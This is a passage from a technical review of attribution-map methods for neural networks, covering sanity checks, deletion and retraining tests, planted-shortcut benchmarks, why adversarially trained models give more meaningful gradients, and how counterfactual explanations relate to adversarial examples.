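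The theorem therefore assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, and that the possible models include functions made of a few linear pieces, as the class of neural networks does. Under these assumptions, no rule for inferring the model's local behaviour from the score has a better worst-case trade-off than random guessing. For example, if a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model whose output rises with an input, it is right at most 10% of the time for some models whose output falls.

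This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. The paper also proves an average-case result for a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 for at least a quarter of the curves. In experiments with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as the input gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

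The image tests covered ten randomly chosen pixels at a time, each considered alone. A single pixel rarely matters much, so the results do not show that maps fail to locate larger regions.

The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, the methods recover its behaviour exactly. The input gradient is correct for sufficiently small changes because it does not depend on a distant baseline. Methods without the two properties, such as Grad-CAM, also fall outside the theorem, though this doesn't make them reliable.

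Another way to test whether a model is sensitive to a feature is to change the inputs and rerun the model. For a watermark of ten pixels, the paper calculates that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A successful adversarial attack also shows sensitivity and takes less computation, but a failed attack does not rule it out.

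## Tests of whether attribution maps find the features a model uses

Judging an attribution map by eye, as people often do, can't show whether it marks the features the model uses. A map that marks the cat in a photograph is wrong if the model recognises cats by the sofas they sit on. If the model relies on a faint pattern in the fur, the map marks the right place but suggests the wrong reason. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a model whose features they already know, usually because they planted them, or an experiment that changes the model or its inputs.

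### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Neither the randomised network nor the one trained on shuffled labels does better than guessing on new images. If a method gives them nearly the same maps as a normally trained network, its maps cannot reflect what the normally trained network learned.

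The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient with negative values set to zero at every rectifier, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. After several layers were randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score changed little. But the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so the input image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar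 images.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results depend on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and a faithful method would then give them similar maps. They describe the task as a confounder because it determines both the trained model and the images:

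model ← task → image → map

However, the tests compare maps of the same image, which already blocks this path. The objection is better understood as a concern about generality, because a method that is insensitive to the model on one task can be sensitive to it on another.

Yona and Greenfeld showed this with guided backpropagation. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. For complete digits, the trained network's maps clearly differed from a random network's. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, so that only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures.

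Guided backpropagation's maps therefore do depend on the model. The method's failure on ordinary photographs still matters, because people would use it on such images. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing such a test means little, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass on their tasks.

In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) compared 30,000 small image classifiers that had the same architecture but different training choices, such as the optimiser or the activation function. They measured how much each choice affected the predictions and how much it affected the attribution maps. As a baseline, they used an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, for which the two effects correlate perfectly. For input gradients and integrated gradients, the correlation was only moderate, even in accurate networks.

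They then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the maps to estimate how much of training choices' influence on the maps bypasses the prediction. Real methods fell further from the ideal as networks became more accurate. For Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, most of the influence bypassed the prediction.

The experiment shows that training choices can change the maps much more than the predictions, which is a reason not to transfer an explanation from one network to another. Karimi and colleagues regard this sensitivity to training as a defect, but a faithful explanation should depend on how a network reaches its prediction as well as on the prediction itself. If one accurate network recognises a cat by its ears and another by its whiskers, their maps should differ even though their predictions agree. The experiment does not show which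 maps are wrong.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to change the image. In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and track the probability of the predicted class. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones that matter, the probability should fall quickly, giving a small area under the probability curve. In the insertion test, researchers add pixels in the same order, and a large area is better.

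Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, designed a method called SHAPE to discredit these tests. It covers random parts of an image with 6,000 different masks and gives each pixel the score

SHAPE = f(x) − average of f over the masks that hide the pixel

where f is the probability of the class. The table compares it with Grad-CAM, a variant called Grad-CAM++, and RISE, an older method based on random masks.

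| Method | ResNet-50: insertion | Deletion | ResNet-101: insertion | Deletion | VGG16: insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| RISE | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| SHAPE | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

SHAPE beat both versions of Grad-CAM on all three networks and roughly matched RISE. Yet most of SHAPE's maps are scattered blotches, often outside the object. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the tests are unreliable and that people need to judge explanations too.

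This argument assumes that a good explanation must be readable. If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a faithful map may well look like blotches, and human judges would reject it because they could not read it.

SHAPE is also less of a trick than it seems. RISE scores a pixel by the average output over masks that leave it visible. Suppose that each mask leaves a pixel visible with probability p. The average over all masks is p times the RISE score plus (1 − p) times the average over masks that hide the pixel. As long as masking lowers the output, it follows that

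SHAPE = constant + p/(1 − p) · RISE

With unlimited masks of the same kind, the two methods would rank pixels identically, so similar results are expected. Chowdhury and colleagues set p to 0.1, which makes the differences between pixels one ninth as large as in RISE. Chance variation in 6,000 masks could easily obscure such small differences, which may be why the maps look blotchy.

A more serious weakness of the deletion test is that an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because of the gaps themselves. Deletion can also act as an attack, since changing a few pixels was usually enough to fool the standard network that Schott and colleagues tested on handwritten digits. A map that marked such pixels would do very well on the test even if the network did not rely on them in undamaged images.

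Retraining on the altered images deals with the unfamiliar gaps. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked the pixels of every training and test image by the size of the input gradient. They then made one dataset that kept only the top k% of each image's pixels and another that kept only the bottom k%, setting the rest to zero. After training a new network on each, they calculated

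DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients predict the class worse than those with the smallest.

| Data and network | Standard model | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, small fully connected network | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
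| Clothing, small fully connected network | About the same as a random ranking for most k | Positive for all k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten groups), ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

Training against larger perturbations raised the scores on all four datasets.

DiffROAR measures how well a new network can predict the label from the pixels, which may differ from how much the original model relied on them. In the task with one strong input and a hundred weak ones, keeping only the top-ranked input gives 95% accuracy and keeping only the bottom-ranked one gives 62%. The difference of 33 points is a good score, even though the original classifier relies mainly on the weak inputs. The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. The original model's predicted class affects which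 pixels have large gradients, so a new network might learn to recognise the pattern.

### Networks whose features are known

Because nobody knows for certain which features a network uses in real photographs, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, placed at random above or below a block that always contains the same kind of square pattern. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks were using the digit.

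Even so, the gradients of standard networks were large on both the digit and the square, while those of adversarially trained networks were large only on the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To check this, they made a version with the digit always at the top. The gradients of standard networks were then large on the digit but not on the square.

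They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified case where an image consists of d blocks and the signal appears in one randomly chosen block from the first half. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, some maximum-margin classifier has a gradient with the same magnitude in every block of the first half and zero in the second. Training by gradient descent leads to a maximum-margin classifier if it converges. In an experiment with ten single-number blocks, a standard network's gradients were equal at all five positions where the signal could appear, while an adversarially trained network's gradients singled out the position that held it.

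The gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity here. Suppose a model returns x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, where x₁ is 1 and the other inputs are 0. Every input has a gradient of 1, because a small increase in any input would change the output equally. This is useful for finding where an attacker could intervene, but it does not identify the input behind the current prediction. Multiplying each input by its gradient does identify it in this example, because x₁ scores 1 and the others score 0. In BlockMNIST, the same multiplication would not remove the square from the attribution map, because the square's lines are not zero.

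Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in more realistic data: X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on this signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the marked class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

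They then compared each method's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows the average structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Hands: model uses tag | Hands: normal model | Knees: model uses tag | Knees: normal model | Dogs: model uses tag | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
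| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag when the model uses it, but they also mark it when the model does not, so a highlighted tag is not enough to conclude that the model relies on it. With dogs, the input gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal model. Guided backpropagation marked the tag most clearly in both kinds of model, so its high scores in the first column of each pair are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

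All four methods struggled to reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

The benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues has more than one relevant feature per image. It uses silhouettes of artificial birds assembled from six parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, in combinations that determine the class. The correct score for a part is the change in the model's output when the researchers remove it:

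g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

The training data include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create an unfamiliar image. The benchmark also has a version for tabular data with three inputs. The table shows how much each method's scores overlap with the correct ones (1 is perfect) and how well the method distinguishes relevant places in the silhouettes from randomly chosen ones (0.5 is chance).

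| Method | Silhouettes: overlap | Silhouettes: relevant or random place | Tabular data: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | not tested |
| Input gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |

LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, was best at finding the relevant areas of the image and worst at showing how much each part of the bird mattered. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, first split the image into regions, which separates the bird from the blank background. Their maps would therefore look convincing to a person but poorly indicate whether the model used the beak or the tail.

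The gradient does almost perfectly on tabular data largely because the correct score there is the change in output when one input falls by a hundredth of its range, which is close to the definition of a gradient. With the silhouettes, the correct score can be zero for features the model uses. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the model to recognise a bird, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a correct score of zero.

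According to Adebayo and colleagues, synthetic tests in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) showed that attribution methods often credit irrelevant features even when the task needs only simple reasoning, and that their performance varies greatly between tasks.

### Signals that nobody knows to look for

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people reject a faulty model. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants first learned that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, TCAV results, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on a concept the user defined in advance, such as stripes. The table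 gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Normal model: not warned | Normal model: warned | Faulty model: not warned | Faulty model: warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Attribution maps made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, lowering the median from 4 to 3, but not doubtful enough to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

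The measurements suggest that attribution maps have a limited use. They can help confirm a suspicion about a visible signal if the user picks images that contain it and computes the map for the class it indicates. In a well-known example, LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background, which is easy to see and to suspect. But a map can't mark a planted tag on an image that doesn't contain it, so a user who inspects only images without the tag will get no warning.

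The features that ordinary adversarial attacks change are neither visible nor known in advance. Attribution maps show where a feature is but not what it is. If a map highlights a cat's ears, the model may be using their shape or a faint texture that covers them, and a person will naturally assume the shape. When a model relies on many weak inputs spread across the image, the map may not highlight any region. Maps failed with background blur, which is more noticeable than a typical perturbation, so it is doubtful that they would reveal anything fainter.

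Researchers could test this directly by adding an imperceptible pattern, say 2/255 per pixel, to one class of training images. They would first check that adding the pattern to other images switches the trained model's predictions, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the tag. They would then compare the model's attribution maps with those of a model trained without the pattern.

### Editing the suspected feature

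With text, researchers can often skip the map and edit the suspected feature itself. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled examples and writes candidate shortcuts as short programs that return true or false, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second model checks the result. The effect of the pattern is

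effect = average of [ p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text) ]

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern predicts. The classifier counts as exploiting the pattern if removing it lowers this probability significantly and by more than three percentage points.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, BERT exploited nine and RoBERTa six. A strong correlation in the data does not show that a model uses it. Neither model exploited the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, which raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold.

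A training method that discounts the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set that penalises reliance on overlapping words.

On film reviews, the method could test 13 patterns, which were words that strongly predicted whether a review was positive, and it found that the model exploited none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. The edits also had to preserve the sentiment, so they would usually replace one approving word with another. The result shows that the model did not depend on those particular words, but it could still depend on approving words in general.

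This design separates the two meanings of "causal". If an edit that removes a pattern changes the prediction but not the correct label, the pattern causes the output but not the label. This conclusion depends on the quality of the edits. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label. An edit may also change other properties of the text, and the system often removes several patterns together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effects as upper bounds for each pattern.

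The method can find only patterns that a short program can express, which excludes properties such as topic and style. The faint image patterns behind adversarial examples would be even harder to describe. An adversarial attack finds an edit that changes the prediction and preserves the label, but someone still has to work out which feature the edit changed.

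## Why explanations of adversarially trained models look more meaningful

People can often see which feature an attack changed when it fools an adversarially trained model, but usually can't when it fools a standard one. Tsipras and colleagues used PGD to make much larger changes to images than it had made in training. The images that fooled standard models looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those that fooled adversarially trained models took on visible traits of another class and often looked like real examples of it.

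The gradients used to make the attacks differ in the same way. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss at each pixel, with no processing except scaling and clipping. The plots looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones. Later papers call gradients of the second kind "perceptually aligned". Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that people ignore small pixel changes, so a model trained to ignore them should become more like human vision. They called these experiments exploratory. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that claims of this kind still rested mostly on visualisations.

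### Measuring the resemblance

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a gradient g resembles the image x:

alignment = |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖

An image's alignment is the length of its projection onto the gradient of the predicted class's score. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. An image with pixel values (3, 4) and a gradient of (0, 1) has an alignment of 4 and lies 4 from the boundary. If the gradient were (3, 4), both numbers would be 5, the maximum for an image of that length. In this simple case, a more robust classifier must have a gradient that looks more like the image.

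Neural networks are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues tested whether the relationship between robustness and alignment still held. They made classifiers robust by penalising large loss gradients, without using attacked images. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. But for individual ImageNet photographs, they saw no correlation between the two. The product ⟨x, g⟩ was negative about as often as it was positive, so the gradient was about as likely to resemble the photograph's negative as the photograph itself.

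The measure also compares the gradient with the whole image, so a gradient that follows the grass under a cow can raise alignment as much as one that follows the cow. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because the result depends on how the pixels represent colour.

### A model with two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case in which they could calculate the effect of robust training. The label y is +1 or −1, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance V. The best classifier predicts y as the sign of ⟨x, V⁻¹μ⟩, and the gradient of this inner product with respect to x is V⁻¹μ. If the inputs vary independently, this gradient is the class mean μ with each coordinate divided by its variance.

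Suppose the mean is (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The first coordinate differs more between the classes, but the second is more predictive because it varies so little. On its own, the first gives 84% accuracy and the second 98%. The gradient points along (1, 20), far from the direction of the class mean (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.245).

The second coordinate is also the more fragile. A shift of 0.2 is two standard deviations there, but only a fifth of a standard deviation in the first coordinate, and the attacker pays the same for both. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch between the distance natural to the data, measured in standard deviations, and the distance that limits the attacker. In their Theorem 1, the attacker pays a price C for longer perturbations, and the extra loss is proportional to

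Σ [ (1 + 1/(C·vᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

where vᵢ is the variance of coordinate i. With C = 200, the first coordinate contributes 0.01 and the second contributes 3. If both had a variance of 0.505, which keeps the total the same, they would contribute 0.04 together. Equal variances always give the smallest loss for a given total.

The class mean does not appear in this formula. If the second coordinate had a mean of 0, the classifier would ignore it, yet the formula would give the same vulnerability. The vulnerability stays the same because the loss measures how poorly a normal distribution fits the data, and the attacker raises the loss by pushing each point away from the centre of its own class. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't show that fragile directions are predictive.

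Theorem 2 describes what a learner infers from attacked data. It still finds the correct mean, but each variance v becomes

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the strength of the attack. With 1/λ = 0.25, which corresponds to perturbations about 0.5 long, the learned variances are 1.46 and 0.31. The first has risen by about half and the second thirtyfold, so the learner relies much less on the second coordinate. The gradient turns to (1, 0.95), and its cosine with the class mean rises to about 0.84.

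By Theorem 3, the cosine for the least favourable class mean is in general higher after robust training. With these variances, it rises from 0.20 to 0.76. Theorems 2 and 3 use a slightly relaxed attack whose length is fixed only on average. The difference from a fixed-length attack disappears as the number of dimensions grows, so a two-coordinate case is only an illustration.

The table shows how the classifiers perform when an attacker moves each input by 0.5 in the most damaging direction. The last row is for a classifier whose gradient points exactly along the class mean.

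| Classifier | Gradient direction | Cosine with class mean | Share of average score from second coordinate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 20) | 0.24 | 80% | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| Trained under attack | (1, 0.95) | 0.84 | 16% | 88.2% | 69% |
| Gradient along the mean | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 4% | 85.1% | 70% |

Robust training makes the gradient look more like the visible difference between the classes by playing down the more predictive coordinate.

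### Ignoring changes that leave the range of natural images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a different explanation. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin region, called a manifold, in the space of all arrangements. A small change to an image can be split into a part that stays on the manifold, such as a slight turn of a cat's head, and a part that moves off it.

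They prove that a model's gradient lies within the region to the same degree that the model ignores changes that leave the region. If the part of the gradient within the region has length 3 and the part outside has length 4, the outside part makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length. Changes that leave the region then also account for 64% of the model's average squared response to faint random noise. A model that ignored those changes would have a gradient that looks like a natural change to the image.

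Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but a model needs some sensitivity to changes within the region of natural images to tell those images apart. It can become less sensitive to other changes with little loss of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity to changes that leave the region fell first, while sensitivity within it stayed about the same. With still stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

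They also compared the models' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which indicate how to make an image more typical of its class. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate levels of robustness, so making a model more robust does not always make its gradients more meaningful. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a related finding, that the set of images a network classifies as a given concept has fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

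The two explanations seem to conflict over what robust training removes, but they define the best possible classifier on different data. In the two-Gaussian model, the standard classifier is the best possible one for the original data, and robust training makes it less accurate. Srinivas and colleagues argue that moderate robust training brings a model closer to the best possible classifier for slightly perturbed images. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both coordinates in the two-Gaussian example, the best classifier for the noisy data has a gradient along (1, 0.96). This is almost the same direction as after training under attack, because the noise obscures the second coordinate much as the attacker does.

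They still differ on whether the suppressed directions help to classify clean images. The shifted-target experiment suggests that at least some of them do.

Srinivas and colleagues also propose that meaningful gradients highlight the "signal", the part of an image that depends on the label, and ignore the rest, the "distractor". When they added a letter A to pictures of digits, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. The difference was smaller in a standard network. This definition of signal is statistical, so the signal can include the background. If most cows in the data stand on grass, the grass is part of the signal. The background is a distractor if it doesn't depend on the label, as when cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds.

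### Whether meaningful gradients bring robustness

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked whether the relationship also works in reverse. They trained classifiers on clean images only, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ [ 1 − cos(gradient of class t's score, reference gradient for t) ]

The sum runs over all classes t. A reference gradient should show how to make the image look more like class t. The simplest version points from the image towards one arbitrarily chosen training image of that class. The most elaborate version is a diffusion model's gradient for images of class t minus its gradient for images in general.

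The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean images | Perturbation length up to 0.5 | Each pixel changed by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned with one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, limited length | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
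| Adversarial, limited change per pixel | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligning the gradients produced much of the robustness of adversarial training without showing the network any attacked images. Strengthening the alignment term made the network more robust. A vision transformer trained from scratch reached 61.0% accuracy under the length-limited attack with alignment to the diffusion model, compared with 43.0% with adversarial training against that kind of attack.

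The last row of the two-Gaussian table suggests why this works. Pointing the gradient along the class mean makes the classifier stop using the fragile second coordinate, so it becomes robust without training on adversarial examples. The gradient doesn't have to match human perception in any deeper sense. Even the single-picture references, which don't account for what people notice, raised accuracy under the length-limited attack from zero to 46.6%.

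Other ways of making a model robust have a similar effect on its saliency maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks built so that their output cannot change more than their input does. These networks' saliency maps were more focused on relevant parts of the image than those of ordinary networks.

### Why the maps are sparse

Gradients of adversarially trained models are also often sparse, meaning that most pixels have values near zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the usual limit on the attack, which caps how much each pixel can change. Under this limit, adversarial training of a linear model penalises the sum of the absolute weights, a penalty statisticians have long used to push many weights to exactly zero.

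Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, as the dataset and the network's width grow and the attack shrinks. Among the most accurate classifiers, training then favours one with a small average sum of absolute gradients and low complexity. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses, though the two gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Training against length-limited attacks did not increase sparsity by one common measure, which supports the explanation. Sparsity thus depends partly on which limit the researcher chose for the attacker, and that choice is unrelated to which features are causal.

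Sparse maps can also be unstable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that adversarial training raised the Gini index of CIFAR-10 gradients, a measure of how concentrated they are, from 0.49 to 0.68. But the maps changed more for a given change in the model's output. This comparison somewhat disadvantages robust models, because their outputs change less.

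Smoothing the network's internal activity during adversarial training made the maps more stable, and 65 participants rated them as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, which may have little to do with how good the model is. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the smoothed model was 66.6% accurate on clean images, compared with 96.3% for the standard model.

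### A faithful map of a different model

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation of them can be both faithful and meaningful to people. A faithful explanation has to include those features, and people cannot make sense of them. Methods that produce cleaner maps of a standard model must therefore leave out part of what it uses. The researchers conclude that explanations can have both properties only if the model is trained differently.

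SmoothGrad illustrates the difference between changing the map and changing the model. Its cleaner map is exactly the gradient of a second model that averages the original model's scores over noisy copies of the image, but people usually present it as an explanation of the original. In the two-Gaussian case, a map that attributed most of the score to the first coordinate would be right for the adversarially trained classifier but wrong for the standard one, which gets 80% of its average score from the second coordinate.

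The argument applies best to maps that people read by eye. Non-robust features can be meaningful, as the example of a tiny lesion shows, and an explanation could amplify a faint pattern or describe it in words. People can understand "the model relies on fine fur texture" even if they can't see the texture in a photograph. But the conflict remains if people have no concept for the pattern.

A clean map is not necessarily faithful, either. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class score. The class probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes and could be made to trace any outline. The gradient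 of the loss does not change, so plots of it, like those of Tsipras and colleagues, are unaffected. The attacks used in adversarial training also rely on the loss gradient, so that training would not prevent this change, although *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* describes robust classifiers as resistant to such manipulation because the attacks depend on the gradients.

There is some evidence that the clean maps of adversarially trained image classifiers are informative. In retraining tests, Shah and colleagues found that the pixels with the largest gradients predicted the class better than the rest. This may not hold for other kinds of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that outside images, robust features need not match patterns people perceive, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

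Even a faithful map of a robust model does not show that the remaining features are causal. The two-Gaussian calculation uses only means and variances, so its result does not depend on which features are causal. Suppose the first coordinate measures how much grass is in a photograph and the second measures a fine texture in a cow's coat. Adversarial training then shifts the classifier from the coat to the grass. Moayeri and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds. The new map would show a recognisable meadow and describe the model correctly, even though training had reduced the model's reliance on the coat, which is the causal feature.

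## Counterfactual explanations and explanations of attacked inputs

An attribution map scores the inputs as they are, while a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to them that would alter the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For example, a loan applicant earning £30,000 might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

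Researchers make adversarial examples in much the same way as counterfactual explanations, by looking for a small change that alters the answer. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this, calling an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

### Two nearly identical objectives

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two searches formally. Let f(x) be a model's score, with the decision changing at zero. The method of Wachter and colleagues and a well-known attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner look for a new input x′ as follows:

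counterfactual: minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

attack: minimise c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

Here d is a distance, s is the target score, and ℓ is a loss that stays above zero until the model's decision changes. The numbers λ and c set the balance between changing the decision and staying close to the original input.

If the score is linear with weights w, and d is the squared length of the change, the counterfactual changes the input by

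δ = (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the shortest change that reaches the target score. The DeepFool attack changes the input by −f(x)/‖w‖² · w, which is the same change when s = 0. The paper gives a different λ for this match, but its formula reaches the target only as λ approaches zero. With a suitable c, the Carlini–Wagner attack has the same solution.

Some counterfactual methods and attacks search the latent codes of a generative model instead of the inputs, so that the result resembles real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that a counterfactual method and an attack of this kind have identical objectives if they use the same generative model and are allowed to change every feature.

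They also tested neural networks on two sets of personal records: COMPAS, which concerns bail decisions, and Adult, which concerns whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table gives the average rank correlation between the changes a counterfactual method made to a record and the changes an attack made to the same record.

| Attack | COMPAS: gradient-based counterfactual | COMPAS: generative counterfactual | Adult: gradient-based counterfactual | Adult: generative counterfactual |
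|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Generative | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The results depended more on whether the search used a generative model than on whether it was meant to explain or to attack. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including age and race. Tools that advise real applicants usually rule out such changes, which would make counterfactual explanations less similar to adversarial examples.

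### How the distance determines the explanation

A counterfactual explanation can depend as much on the choice of distance as on the model. In the task with one strong input and a hundred weak ones, the typical example has log-odds of 20.94. The table shows the smallest change to the inputs that brings the log-odds to zero under three measures of distance.

| What the search minimises | Change to the strong input | Change to each weak input |
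|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any input | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Length of the change | −1.38 | −0.28 |
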